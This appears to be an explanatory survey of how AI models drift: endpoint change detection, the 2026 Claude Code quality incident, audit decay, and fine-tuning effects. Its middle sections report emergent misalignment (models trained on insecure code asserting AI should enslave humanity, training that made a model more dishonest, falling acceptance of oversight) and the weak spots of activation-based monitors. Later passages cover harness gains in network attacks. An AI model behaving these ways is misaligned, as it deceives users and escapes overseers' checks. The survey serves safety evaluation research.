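Model equality testing (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2025) requires only the model's replies. In the version that Chauvin and colleagues used for comparison, the tester collects ten replies of up to 50 tokens to each of 25 prompts, repeats this later, and counts mismatches between the replies, position by position. If replies from different dates differ more than replies from the same date do, the model has probably changed.

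Text carries much less information than probabilities, so detecting a change from text alone takes many more replies. If an update lowers a token's probability from 60% to 57%, a few readings of the log probability can show it. Someone who sees only the output token would need about four thousand replies from each date to detect the difference reliably.

Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, got round this by looking for prompts on which the model is almost exactly undecided between two first tokens. Suppose that the model gives these tokens scores $z_1$ and $z_2$ and every other token a much lower one. The probability of the first token is

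$$p_1 = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(z_1 - z_2)/T}},$$

where $T$ is the temperature, the setting that controls how random the choice is. If the scores are tied, $p_1$ is 0.5 at any temperature. Now an update raises $z_1$ by 0.01. At a temperature of 1, $p_1$ becomes 0.5025, which nobody would notice. At a temperature of 0.001, it becomes 0.99995. An endpoint that used to alternate between two answers now always gives the same one, and a handful of replies is enough to see it.

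A prompt for which one token is clearly the most likely can't be used to detect a small update at a low temperature, because the model outputs that token every time, both before and after the update. More generally, the paper proves that as the temperature approaches zero, the signal-to-noise ratio of the best possible test goes to infinity for almost any small update if the top tokens are tied, and to zero if they are not.

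Exact ties are common in practice, probably because computers round the scores and the server adds noise, although in theory they should almost never happen. To find them, the researchers sent short random prompts three times each at temperature zero and kept any that gave more than one answer. They found at least one usable prompt for 73% to 78% of 131 commercial endpoints, depending on how hard they searched. A prompt that works on one model rarely works on another, so each model needs its own search.

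The researchers then collected 50 reference replies to each of five such prompts per endpoint (one endpoint had only one) and requested three new replies to each prompt every day. Over 23 days they found 8 lasting changes on 53 endpoints. The host Together AI publicly confirmed one of these changes in its changelog, which records that on January 29 it redirected requests for one Mistral model to a different, larger one.

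Both papers compared the methods on models that the researchers had altered themselves. The score in the next table is the probability that a method gives a stronger signal for an altered model than for an unaltered one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The costs are for checking once an hour for a year at GPT-4.1's prices.

| Method | Tests | Cost per year | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-probability tracking | 2025 | $0.14 | 0.92 |
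| 100 algebra questions | 2025 | $332 | 0.88 |
| Model equality testing | 2025 | $146 | 0.67 |
| Undecided inputs | 2026 | $2.20 | 0.90 |
| Model equality testing at temperature zero | 2026 | $67 | 0.88 |

The 2026 tests used more models and a wider range of alterations, so scores are comparable only within the same year. Monitoring an endpoint for changes now costs less than almost anything else an evaluator does with it.

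### Checking every hour without constant false alarms

If a test wrongly reports a change 5% of the time, running it every hour will produce about 438 false alarms a year on a model that never changes. A threshold of 12 standard deviations removes most of them, but it's a rule of thumb with no known error rate.

Sequential tests are designed to limit the chance of a false alarm over the whole period of monitoring. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (Leshin, Shah and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitoring system built on this idea. Every few hours, the system sends an endpoint 800 short requests, turns the replies into lists of numbers that represent their content, and compares these with a baseline set using a permutation test. It then uses e-values to combine the results of all the tests since the baseline.

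An e-value is like the total held by a gambler who starts with 1 dollar and bets at fair odds against the claim that nothing has changed. If the claim is true, her expected total never rises above 1 dollar, however many times she bets, and the chance that she ever reaches 20 dollars is at most 1 in 20. A tester can therefore check the total after every bet and raise the alarm at 20 dollars, with at most a 5% chance of ever raising a false alarm.

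Small changes take longer to detect because a weak signal takes time to build up. Leshin and colleagues' system raised the alarm at the next check after they changed a model's family, version, serving software or numerical format, but it took 18 checks to detect a drop in temperature from 0.7 to 0.6.

The guarantee holds only if each bet is fair given all the earlier ones. That condition may fail here because every check uses the same baseline, so an unusual baseline would distort them all. Leshin and colleagues don't give their threshold or their exact rule for combining results, so readers can't verify the false-alarm rate. Three of the four authors work for Project VAIL, which runs the monitoring service.

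### What an alarm means for quality and safety

In December 2025 the system flagged an endpoint run by the host Parasail, which confirmed that it had switched hardware providers after a machine failed. The alarm was correct, but it did not show that the answers had become worse. In one of the 37 cases from 2025, the names of the returned tokens changed while their probabilities stayed the same, probably because the host had made a superficial change to how it split text into tokens.

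Some endpoints vary so constantly that it is hard to single out any one change. In November 2025 Leshin and colleagues monitored Kimi K2 at several hosts. Nearly every check at DeepInfra triggered an alarm, while none did at the endpoint run by Moonshot, the model's developer.

A harmful change can also go unnoticed. A provider could shorten a model's answers at busy times without affecting the first token. It could also add a filter that acts only on questions about weapons, which might leave the reply to "x" unchanged.

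The sensible response to an alarm is to run a proper test of whatever the customer cares about. In *Test Before You Deploy*, Chishti, Oyinloye and Li (2026) suggest that customers write down their requirements in advance and check each one separately. For example, they might require that more than 95% of a programming assistant's database code passes its tests, all its structured output is valid and none of its code fails a security check. Their evidence of silent changes is weak. A database function from Claude Sonnet 4 passed every test one day and failed one the next, but they also saw identical prompts pass in one run and fail in another, so the difference between days may have been chance.

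### Claude Code in March and April 2026

Some changes can't be detected at the endpoint because they happen in the harness. In early March 2026, users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, began to complain that it was getting worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, published in April, traced the complaints to three changes in the product.

| In force | Change | Effect |
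|---|---|---|
| March 4 to April 7 | Default reasoning effort lowered from high to medium, to shorten waits | Users found the agent less intelligent |
| March 26 to April 10 | Old reasoning deleted when a user returned after an hour, to make resuming faster | A bug repeated the deletion at every turn, so the agent became forgetful and repetitive |
| April 16 to April 20 | New instruction to write at most 25 words between actions and usually at most 100 at the end | Worse code, in combination with other changes to the prompt |

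Internal tests of the first change showed slightly lower intelligence and much shorter waits on most tasks, which Anthropic judged a worthwhile tradeoff. It announced the change inside the product, and most users kept the new default even after Anthropic made the setting easier to find. Enough users objected that Anthropic reversed the decision a month later. The tests were roughly accurate, but they couldn't show how much intelligence users would give up for speed.

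The second change passed human and automated code reviews, several kinds of software test and a period of use by Anthropic's own staff. The bug appeared only in sessions left idle for more than an hour, so a test that ran a new session without a long break would never have triggered it. Two unrelated experiments also made the bug hard to reproduce inside the company, and finding the cause took over a week.

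Before the third change, Anthropic tested the new prompt for several weeks and saw no decline on the evaluations it had chosen. After the complaints, it ran a broader set of evaluations, removing lines from the prompt to see what each one did. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic withdrew the instruction. Anthropic gives no margin of error, and a drop that size on one test out of many could be noise, so the evidence that the instruction made the models worse is weaker than the evidence that the bug did.

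Users noticed the problem before tests detected it. Because the three changes affected different groups on different dates, they looked like a vague general decline, and at first Anthropic could not tell the complaints from the normal variation in feedback. It credits the people who sent reports through the product or posted specific examples that its engineers could reproduce.

Anthropic has since promised to run a broad set of evaluations on each model for every change to Claude Code's system prompt, and to continue testing the effect of individual lines. More of its staff will use the same build as the public. It will test changes that might reduce intelligence for longer and release them gradually. It is also extending its automated code review, because Opus 4.7 found the bug when given the faulty code and the related repositories, although Opus 4.6 did not.

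According to Anthropic, none of this affected the API, the endpoint that outside programs use. Claude Code was sending it different requests, with a lower effort setting, an incomplete history or an extra instruction. Someone sending "x" to the API every hour with fixed settings would have seen nothing unusual during the seven weeks. To catch these problems, an evaluator would have had to test Claude Code itself, including sessions left idle for an hour and then resumed.

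By contrast, an earlier incident, in 2025, involved faults in Anthropic's own infrastructure. They degraded up to 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 and went undetected for weeks, as Chauvin and colleagues note. A monitor at the endpoint might have caught them.

### The same snapshot a year later

*Auditing a Moving Target* tested whether a fairness audit of a dated model snapshot, OpenAI's gpt-4.1-2025-04-14, still held after a year. The audits on September 14, 2025 and September 14, 2026 used byte-identical prompts. In each trial, the model received a startup's pitch and returned an amount to invest. Only the founder's name and university varied, across 216 profiles with 25 repetitions each.

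The audit measured nine effects, such as the advantage of having attended an elite university. Together, the nine differed between the two years by more than chance would explain (p = 0.005). The elite advantage fell from 0.47 to 0.37 standard deviations, and the advantage of French names over white American ones fell from 0.30 to zero. A third run five weeks later did not differ detectably from the second, which suggests that ordinary variation between runs does not fully explain the change.

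This is moderate evidence at best. Only 36 names represented all the founders, and once the analysis accounts for this and for testing nine effects at once, none of the individual changes is statistically reliable. The 2025 run has no record of which model answered, and a single repeat is not enough to estimate the normal variation between runs. The cause is also unknown. OpenAI says it changes its infrastructure a few times a year and that this can alter a model's output, but no document records such a change between the two audits.

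Huang (2026) lists another case in the supplement to *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, in which a model's behaviour drifted while its identifier stayed the same. He counts the date on which the model was served as part of the system he measured.

### When an audit expires

New York City requires employers to commission an independent bias audit of automated hiring tools, and the result counts as evidence for up to a year. Of the four models that *Auditing a Moving Target* covered in September 2025, only the GPT-4.1 snapshot was still available under the same name and by the same route a year later. Providers' stated notice periods for retiring a generally available model ranged from none to six months. In the two cases where the paper could compare policy with practice, OpenAI and Mistral each gave three months' notice instead of the stated six, although OpenAI's policy allows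 less for safety or legal reasons.

Some of the 2025 findings also held for newer models. Every model favoured founders from elite universities in all 16 runs on the original pitch, across five providers. A claim that current models have this preference would have remained true for the year, but a claim about its size or form would not. DeepSeek's older model funded these founders 7 percentage points more often than others, and its successor did so 33 points more often. Among founders who received money, however, the gap in the amount shrank from about 30,000 euros to about 9,000, so an auditor who tracked only the amounts would have reported that the bias was shrinking.

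*Auditing a Moving Target* recommends repeating an audit whenever the provider announces a retirement or a redirect, instead of on a fixed date. That would have been enough for three of the four models. Nobody announced a change to the GPT-4.1 snapshot, so an organisation using it would have needed to monitor the endpoint or repeat the audit without waiting for an announcement.

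## Fine-tuned models: measuring the shift and predicting it

A company that fine-tunes a model on its own examples at least knows when the model changed. Full fine-tuning adjusts every weight. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a very common method that needs less computing power, keeps the original weights fixed and trains a small set of additional ones. After either method, the developer's published safety results describe a model that the company no longer uses.

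The topic of the fine-tuning data is a poor guide to whether earlier evaluation results still apply. The same weights produce a model's medical advice, its refusals and its jokes, so training on one subject can change behaviour on the others. In 2024, Qi and colleagues found that fine-tuning on entirely harmless data can make a model less likely to refuse dangerous requests.

### Emergent misalignment

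Narrowly harmful data can do more damage. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models to write insecure computer code and then asked them about unrelated subjects. The models sometimes asserted that AI should enslave humanity. Researchers call it emergent misalignment when narrow training makes a model behave badly across many subjects. *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026) cites rates of misaligned answers of roughly 20% for GPT-4o and 50% for the newer GPT-4.1. The same insecure code had little effect when the training examples presented it as educational.

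These rates don't carry over to other models. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) found consistent emergent misalignment in only 2 of 12 open models, and suggested that it rarely appears below a certain size. Yet *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) found that training Llama-3.3-70B on risky financial advice raised its rate of misaligned answers from 0% to about 41%, even though the model is well below the sizes where the first paper saw the effect. The training data probably matters at least as much as model size.

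Training data that looks ordinary can also make a model behave worse. *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues, 2026) cites a case reported by Anthropic, in which training on a set of business-skill examples made Claude Opus 4.7 more dishonest. The side effect was discovered after deployment.

### An instrument with a stated precision

Many studies of emergent misalignment report rates below 1% for open models, which makes changes hard to measure. Kaplan calculates that telling a rate of 0.4% from one of 0.9% takes about 4,000 independent replies from each model, but a widely used test has only eight questions. His October 2026 preprint describes a behavioural test designed so that models start further from zero and the evaluator knows the smallest change the test can detect.

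The test uses stems, each a single question about one tendency, such as whether the model would accept being stopped by its operator. Another model rewrites each stem in six ways. Thirty stems cover self-interest (does the model decline resources or access that its task doesn't need?) and thirty cover acceptance of oversight. The test also includes 35 harmful requests from an existing benchmark, without paraphrases. A separate language model classifies each reply as aligned or not, and hedged answers count as not aligned. Because answers to six versions of one question tend to agree, the analysis treats the 180 self-interest prompts as 30 independent items.

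Kaplan then created drift of known strength. Each training set contained the same 6,000 medical questions, and he varied the share of subtly harmful answers from 0% to 100%, with correct answers making up the rest. He compared each resulting model with the one trained only on correct answers, because a comparison with the original model would have mixed the effect of the harmful answers with the effect of fine-tuning in general.

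For the null test, every version of every model answered all the questions twice. Across 40 versions and settings, the two self-interest scores typically differed by about 3 percentage points, and the 95% interval for the difference excluded zero in 2 cases, the number expected by chance. The classifier caused 2–16% of the variability in the main comparisons. Most of the rest came from randomness in the models' answers, so adding questions would improve the test more than using a better classifier. Moving the unmodified model to another server shifted its score by up to 3 points, and the null test could not detect this noise.

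The smallest change that the test would catch 80% of the time is

$$(1.96 + 0.84) \times \text{SE} = 2.8 \times \text{SE},$$

where SE is the standard error of the difference, 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level and 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection. One comparison had a standard error of about 1.1 points, so it could detect a change of 3.2 points. For a model with more variable answers the limit was 10.8 points. Since the standard error shrinks with the square root of the number of stems, detecting a 5-point change in that model would take $30 \times (10.8/5)^2$, or about 140 stems.

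### The same weights with reasoning on and off

Kaplan tested two small open models: Qwen3.5-9B, which can write out its reasoning before it answers unless the user switches this off, and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which has no reasoning phase. The table shows the percentage-point change in the share of aligned self-interest answers, relative to the model trained only on correct medical advice, with 95% intervals in brackets where the paper states them.

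| Harmful share of training data | Qwen, reasoning on | Qwen, reasoning off | Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.0 [−2.3, +2.6] | −4.7 | Not tested |
| 50% | −0.9 [−3.3, +1.5] | −15.0 | Not tested |
| 75% | −1.2 [−3.2, +1.4] | −30.4 [−39.7, −21.2] | −18.6 [−26.4, −10.0] |
| 90% | −8.7 [−13.6, −4.2] | −36.1 | −26.5 |
| 100% | −12.1 [−16.5, −7.9] | −42.9 [−53.5, −31.7] | −30.6 |

With reasoning on, Qwen looked unharmed until 90% of its training answers were harmful, but with reasoning off, the same weights became steadily less aligned as the harmful share rose. When that share was 75%, a tester who left reasoning on would have detected no change and could have ruled out a fall of more than about 3 points (the lower end of the 90% interval was −2.9). A customer who switched reasoning off to save money would have had a model that gave aligned answers 57% of the time instead of 88%.

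A little reasoning is enough to make the difference. In a separate experiment at the 75% dose, the fall was 21 points with no reasoning and 5 points after 256 tokens of reasoning, although in most cases the software cut the reasoning off before the model had finished. Replacing the reasoning with 256 tokens of dots, or of one repeated sentence, reduced the fall from 23 points to 15. That result is less certain, and Kaplan labels it exploratory.

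Kaplan describes reasoning as hiding the drift, but there is little sign that the model privately plans something bad and then writes a harmless answer. The reasoning was aligned about as often as the answers, and misaligned reasoning followed by an aligned answer made up less than 2% of replies. It seems more likely that the training mainly changed how the model behaves when it answers directly, because the training examples contained no reasoning. The medical results fit this explanation. At the 75% dose, Qwen gave harmful answers to 42% of new medical questions with reasoning off and to 2% with reasoning on, so even the narrow behaviour that the training taught mostly failed to carry over to answers given after reasoning. Fine-tuning on the same answers with reasoning included would test the explanation directly, but Kaplan has not done this.

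The contrast at 75% may also be slightly overstated. In the main experiments, attempts in which Qwen used up its token limit without answering were discarded and retried. When Kaplan instead cut the reasoning off at 4,096 tokens and made the model answer, he detected a fall of about 4 points at the same dose.

Averaging different tendencies into one score would have hidden the change. In a preliminary run with reasoning on, the fully harmful training set lowered the average over seven tendencies by 2.6 points, with an interval from −8.2 to +2.4, while self-interest by itself fell by about 18 points. Kaplan chose self-interest for the main study partly because of that result. Choosing a measure this way tends to exaggerate the effect, so he wrote new questions and got the 12-point fall in the table.

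Training on correct advice also had side effects, although the evidence for them is mixed. According to the classifier, it lowered the refusal rate on harmful requests by 19 points for Llama and by 31 points for Qwen with reasoning off, compared with the original models. A second judge, which graded replies from 1 to 7, did not confirm either drop. It rated Llama's replies slightly safer than before and Qwen's only slightly less safe.

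These results come from one author's preprint on two small models that he deliberately altered. Most doses had a single training run, so the jump between 75% and 90% may lie elsewhere for another model or training recipe. Risky financial advice had a 41-point effect on Llama, larger than that of medical advice, but only a marginal effect on Qwen with reasoning on. The broader finding is that a safety result measured with reasoning on may not hold for the same weights with reasoning off. This finding rests on much larger differences and is easy for others to check.

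### Trait directions inside the model

Anyone with access to a model's weights can also look for drift in its activations, the numbers it computes at each layer while processing text. In *Persona Vectors* (2025), Chen, Arditi and colleagues proposed a way to do this for character traits such as a tendency to flatter or invent facts.

The researcher prompts the model to display a trait, prompts it again to display the opposite, and averages the activations in each case. The normalised difference is the trait's direction, or persona vector:

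$$v = \frac{\bar{h}^{+} - \bar{h}^{-}}{\lVert \bar{h}^{+} - \bar{h}^{-} \rVert},$$

where $\bar{h}^{+}$ is the average activation with the trait and $\bar{h}^{-}$ the average without it. Real activations have thousands of components, but two are enough to show the arithmetic. If the averages are (4, 5) and (1, 1), the difference is (3, 4), its length is 5, and $v$ is (0.6, 0.8).

To screen a training set, the researcher runs its answers through the model before fine-tuning and projects their average activation onto $v$. An average of (3, 2) gives 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 2 = 3.4. Suppose the model's own answers to the same prompts average (2, 1), which gives 2.0. The training answers are 1.4 further along the trait's direction, so training on them should push the model towards the trait.

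According to *Knowingly Wrong* (Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues, 2026), which built on this work, the earlier work found a strong correlation between how far a model moved along a vector during fine-tuning and how strongly it expressed the trait afterwards. That correlation relies on measuring the trained model, so it supports using the vectors to detect drift. Predicting drift from the training data alone is harder.

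Both uses work only if a direction found in the original model keeps its meaning after further training, and there is some evidence that it does. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) found that directions from early in a model's pretraining could still steer the finished model.

A single persona vector can detect most cases of dangerous misalignment, but it raises many false alarms. In *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026) checked four models every ten training steps and called a model dangerous once more than 6% of its answers were misaligned. On data not used to set up the monitor, a single "evil" vector missed 3.7% of the dangerous checkpoints and wrongly flagged 25.5% of the safe ones. Combining seven trait directions reduced these rates to 1.8% and 2.0%.

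Even the better monitor gave little advance warning. Across 24 training runs that turned dangerous, it flagged the danger before the behaviour crossed the threshold in 4, at the same check in 16 and afterwards in 4. It also needed recalibrating for new models. When Nghiem and colleagues applied the seven-direction monitor to a larger Qwen model without recalibrating it, it missed every dangerous check, and after recalibration it still missed 16% of them.

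Kaplan used the same code to take readings from his own models. Qwen's reading for power-seeking rose steadily with the harmful share of the training data. At a 75% harmful share, both the reading and the change in behaviour with reasoning off had reached 71% of their full shift. However, training on correct advice alone had moved the reading about twice as far as the harmful content moved it beyond that, without making the model more self-interested. An evaluator with no harmless fine-tune for comparison would have raised a false alarm.

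The training method also affects the shift. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) describes an experiment in which Drake and Eberstadt trained a 32-billion-parameter model on the same insecure code using either LoRA or full fine-tuning. Only LoRA moved the model along the misaligned persona's direction. A method that examines only the data and the model before fine-tuning cannot predict this difference.

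### Predicting the shift from the training data

The clearest failure of persona vectors as a forecasting method comes from training models on false facts. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues created two training sets for each of 12 recent news events whose outcomes Qwen3.6-27B could already state correctly. Both sets asserted the same false outcome. For the first, they instructed a model to state the falsehood and never say that it was false. For the second, they described a world in which it was true. They removed these instructions before training, so neither set contained anything openly harmful.

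The first method caused more misalignment for 11 of the 12 facts, even though the two kinds of data had similar projections on all eight traits tested. The projections did distinguish false data from true, so they are useful for warning of a problem but not for predicting how bad it will be. Ordinary content filters did worse, flagging at most 2.2% of any false dataset, although they caught 76–99% of openly harmful advice.

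Misalignment correlated closely with how strongly the trained model still represented the true fact while asserting the false one. For the first method, the correlation was 0.96 on one set of test questions, excluding a fact about Pluto that did not fit the pattern, and 0.77 on another set. This lingering belief can only be measured after training, but a similar measure taken beforehand also predicted misalignment in a cruder experiment. The less the original model believed a set of wrong answers on mathematics, trivia, cooking or sport, the more misaligned it became after training on them, with correlations above 0.8 on the first set of test questions and above 0.7 on the second. Each domain had only five levels of wrongness, though, so these correlations are weaker evidence than they seem.

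Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *From Data to Behavior*, tried to predict the actual rates. They averaged the activations that the training examples produced in the model before fine-tuning, then added a multiple of this average to that model's activations while it answered test questions. They used the altered answers as their forecast. The table shows their results for Qwen3-14B, fine-tuned on data that looked unrelated to the preference it was meant to create. The last two columns give the multiplicative error of their forecast and of the no-change baseline.

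| Stated favourite | Before training | Forecast | After training | Forecast's error | No-change error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Panda | 13.4% | 25.8% | 30.0% | 1.2 | 2.2 |
| The UK | 5.4% | 13.0% | 11.2% | 1.2 | 2.1 |
| Ronald Reagan | 9.4% | 22.0% | 98.4% | 4.5 | 10.5 |
| New York City | 75.8% | 83.0% | 3.4% | 24 | 22 |

The forecast beat the baseline in three cases out of four, but it missed most of the rise for Reagan and got the direction wrong for New York. For unsafe answers, its average error over four datasets was 4.0 percentage points, compared with 4.2 for assuming no change. These figures may overstate the method's accuracy, because Wang and colleagues tried a range of multiples and used the best result as the prediction. Someone forecasting before training the model couldn't choose the multiple this way, because they would have no outcome to compare against.

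*Alignment Forecasting* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, 2026) is a larger study in which the forecaster predicted only whether a given failure would become more common. It combined 17 models, 32 datasets and 16 kinds of failure, such as flattery and deception, into more than 5,000 questions. An increase counted only if it was statistically significant and larger than the drift that harmless fine-tuning caused in the same model. The final test used the five most capable models and some of the datasets, all of which had been held back from the forecaster.

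The forecaster uses a simple statistical model to estimate the probability that fine-tuning will make a given failure more common. Its four inputs are how often fine-tuning had that effect in earlier runs, the target model's failure rate before training, and two ratings by a language model that had read the training data. The ratings cover how strongly the data push towards that failure and how broadly they push towards bad behaviour. Given one case where the failure increased and one where it didn't, the forecaster gave the first a higher probability 80% of the time. Leading language models given the data and a prompt scored between 48% and 65%, where guessing would score 50%.

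The target model's earlier failure rate was almost useless on its own for predicting which failures fine-tuning would make worse, with a score of 41%. This is a problem for anyone who relies on a safety test of the original model. Most of the useful information came from the training data.

People find such data hard to judge. Ye and colleagues showed machine-learning researchers examples from 64 training sets with side effects of varying subtlety. In 63% of trials, the researchers identified a behaviour that the data would cause, compared with 50% expected from guessing. A leading language model reached 86% on the same sets. Prompted models scored poorly in *Alignment Forecasting*, but their task was harder. They had to decide whether each of 16 failures would rise by more than a threshold in a particular model, not just recognise a behaviour that a dataset causes.

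*Alignment Forecasting* measured failures with multiple-choice questions, and its results may not carry over to conversation. When the researchers used their forecasts to remove suspicious examples from a real training set, the four models they trained on the remainder chose fewer bad answers in the multiple-choice test. In simulated conversations with one of those models, GPT-4.1, misaligned behaviour rose by 0.09 with the filter and 0.13 without it, a difference within the margin of error.

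## The same model tested later with better tools

A capability score from weak elicitation is a lower bound. The same model can score higher months later, without any fine-tuning, if testers find a better prompt, build a better harness or pay for longer runs. How well the early score predicts later ones depends on how far it is below the model's real ability.

The bound isn't strict, because noise can push a score too high. If a tester tries ten harnesses and reports the best result, that result will partly reflect luck.

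### Converting gains into training compute

In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) reviewed techniques for improving a finished model, which they call post-training enhancements. Some add tools, better prompts or a harness. Others generate many answers and choose one, or fine-tune the model cheaply on better data.

Five points on a maths test and five points on a reading test may represent very different gains, so Davidson and colleagues convert both into training compute. Suppose that a model trained with compute $C$ scores $p$, and the enhancement lifts this to $p^*$. If an unenhanced model would need compute $C'$ to score $p^*$, then

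$$\text{compute-equivalent gain} = \frac{C'}{C}.$$

In one case, a model with 6 billion parameters wrote 100 answers to each maths problem, and a second copy of the model, fine-tuned to spot correct solutions, picked the best. This beat a model with 175 billion parameters that gave one answer to each problem. The larger model had taken about 26 times as much compute to train, so the method improved results by more than a 26-fold increase in training compute did. Fine-tuning the second copy took about 0.05% of the original training compute, but producing each final answer took roughly 200 times as much compute as before.

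Often no larger model is available for a direct comparison, so researchers have to estimate the equivalent compute from a trend. In another case, a better way of training the answer-picker raised a maths score by 8 points, while using 200 times as much training compute raised it by 20. If every doubling of compute adds the same number of points, the 8-point gain is equivalent to using $200^{8/20}$, or about 8, times as much training compute.

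Most of the techniques in the review had a gain above 5 on at least one test, but the gains don't carry over well between tasks. A model with access to a calculator, a search engine and a translator matched models trained with 20 times the compute on maths and factual questions, but was hardly better at translation. The measure is also unreliable where extra training compute improves performance very little. The trend method gives one maths technique a gain of 1.2 million, and Davidson and colleagues consider some of their estimates of this kind implausible. They ran no experiments, and the papers they drew on may have mostly used tests that suited the new technique.

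### A year of work on GPT-4's harness

METR (2024), a research organisation that measures what AI agents can do, tested OpenAI models on 195 fairly easy tasks, such as building a small web server or repairing a broken one. In the simplest harness, GPT-4 succeeded on 5% of the tasks before OpenAI had trained it to follow instructions, and the version released in June 2023 succeeded on 30%. The gain from this extra training was about as large as the gain from moving from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 in METR's best harness.

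METR then kept the June version of the model and changed only the harness around it. Successive harnesses had more tools and better prompts, roughly following METR's own progress over a year. With the last harness, the model generated eight possible actions at each step, and a second model, trained on 8,947 human ratings, chose one. The success rate rose from 30% to 38%, but each figure has a margin of about 6 points and the rise was not statistically significant.

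METR tentatively concluded that once a developer has competently trained a model to act as an agent, outsiders can't easily make it dramatically more capable. It is easier to make a model perform worse, and with the same model, two popular open-source harnesses did noticeably worse than METR's simplest one.

A later comparison gave a similar result. METR (2026) measured the time horizons of Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5 in its own plain harnesses and in the developers' programming agents, Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. METR then resampled its data at random many times and counted how often each agent outperformed the plain harness. Claude Code did so in 50.7% of the samples and Codex in 14.5%, so neither was clearly better than the plain harness. Quadrupling the token budget for Opus 4.5 in Claude Code barely changed its horizon. The agents may be at a disadvantage in such tests because they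 are designed to work with a human user. GPT-5 in Codex, for example, often finished by offering further help when no user was present.

Other harness changes have had large effects. Anthropic describes a test of six models on ten simulated computer networks. None of the models completed a full attack on any network with ordinary tools, but with Incalmo, a toolkit for such attacks, models succeeded on nine of the ten. A safety report based on the first runs would have badly understated what the same weights could do.

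Gundlach, Brown and colleagues looked for such effects on a public leaderboard that runs 18 models in more than one harness. In the strongest cases, switching from a general harness to a specialised one gave the same accuracy for about a hundredth of the cost. But on a test of general assistants, the same switch helped some models and hurt others. On most tests, the models' ranking depended heavily on the harness. The researchers call this a first pass, and all their comparisons depend on the one general harness they used as a baseline.

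These results are compatible if a better harness helps mainly when the old one lacked something the task needs. METR's plain harnesses already let a model run commands and see the results, which is most of what a programming task requires. If this explanation is right, a tester can't estimate the gain from a better harness without knowing what the current one lacks.

### More tokens, higher scores

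The easiest way to raise a score is often to let the model work for longer. In METR's 2024 experiment, this had stopped helping by 500,000 tokens per task. *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the security company Irregular, reports that newer models can use far more. Older models tended to lose track of their work or fail to recover from mistakes, so a bigger token budget mostly raised the cost. Models from November 2025 onwards productively used budgets 10 to 50 times larger than usual. About 8% of AISI's hacking tasks were solved only when it raised the limit from 10 million to 50 million tokens.

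AISI found that each doubling of the token budget added roughly the same number of percentage points to the success rate. As an illustration, it suggests that a model with 5% success at 2 million tokens might reach 30% at 50 million, which is about 5.4 points for each of 4.6 doublings. The next 5.4 points would take another 50 million tokens per attempt, so finding a model's ceiling quickly gets expensive. But a single run at 50 million tokens cost AISI only about $10 on average, which most attackers could afford.

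A fixed token budget distorts time-horizon estimates most, because it cuts off the longest tasks first. In AISI's *More compute, more capability*, the tokens an agent needed rose roughly in proportion to the time a skilled person would take, from thousands for a one-minute task to millions for a one-hour task. For the best current models, the 80% horizon on AISI's hacking tasks was about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens and 14 hours with 50 million, though the 14-hour figure is probably rough. AISI also says that without the lower cap, the latest models succeed too often for it to calculate a horizon.

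Outside hacking, the benefit varies widely. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) gave six models much larger budgets than evaluators normally use. When the history grew too long, the harness replaced the earlier part with a summary (compaction).

| Test | Usual budget (tokens) | Larger budget (tokens) | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
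| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | Up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | Up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The small gains on the two programming tests are weak evidence about how much larger budgets help with programming, because the usual budgets on those tests were already large. AISI reports that raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance on the same two tests by about 25%. On HealthBench, however, a budget 600 times larger made almost no difference. The FrontierMath figure is based on only 12 problems, and the gain varied widely from model to model.

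These scores also depend on a generous rule. Models could submit up to 999 answers, and a task with a right-or-wrong answer counted as solved if any submission was correct. On Humanity's Last Exam, repeated answers added 9.3 points when the model got no feedback and 25.2 points when the harness reported whether each answer was correct. Such feedback is realistic for a hacker, who can see whether a break-in worked, but someone asking an expert question usually can't provide it because they don't know the answer. When McFadyen and colleagues counted only the first or last answer in the runs without feedback, success rates fell on most tests, partly because models sometimes replaced a good answer with a worse one.

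A tester can also divide a large token budget among several short attempts instead of using it all on one long one. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) compared the two using Elo ratings, the chess system in which a 400-point lead means odds of 10 to 1. Among eleven independent, equally good attempts, each is equally likely to be the best, so the best of ten beats the eleventh with odds of 10 to 1. Keeping the best of ten attempts is therefore worth exactly 400 points over making one. Several agents, each working in a single long session, gained more than 400 points per tenfold increase in budget when budgets were small, but all of them gained less by the largest budgets, up to 100 million tokens, where splitting the budget had become the better choice.

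That advantage disappears if nobody can tell which attempt is best. *Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents* (2026) found that ten models could generate good answers but could not reliably choose them. Performance also plateaued in long sessions, but the paper did not test methods that compress the history, such as the compaction that AISI used.

### GPT-6 Astra on two harnesses

In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra received two scores on ARC-AGI-3 on the same day, 62.7% and 99.9%. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small turn-based games without instructions, so players must work out the rules and the goal. Scores are higher when players need fewer actions compared with human players. People can solve all of the games.

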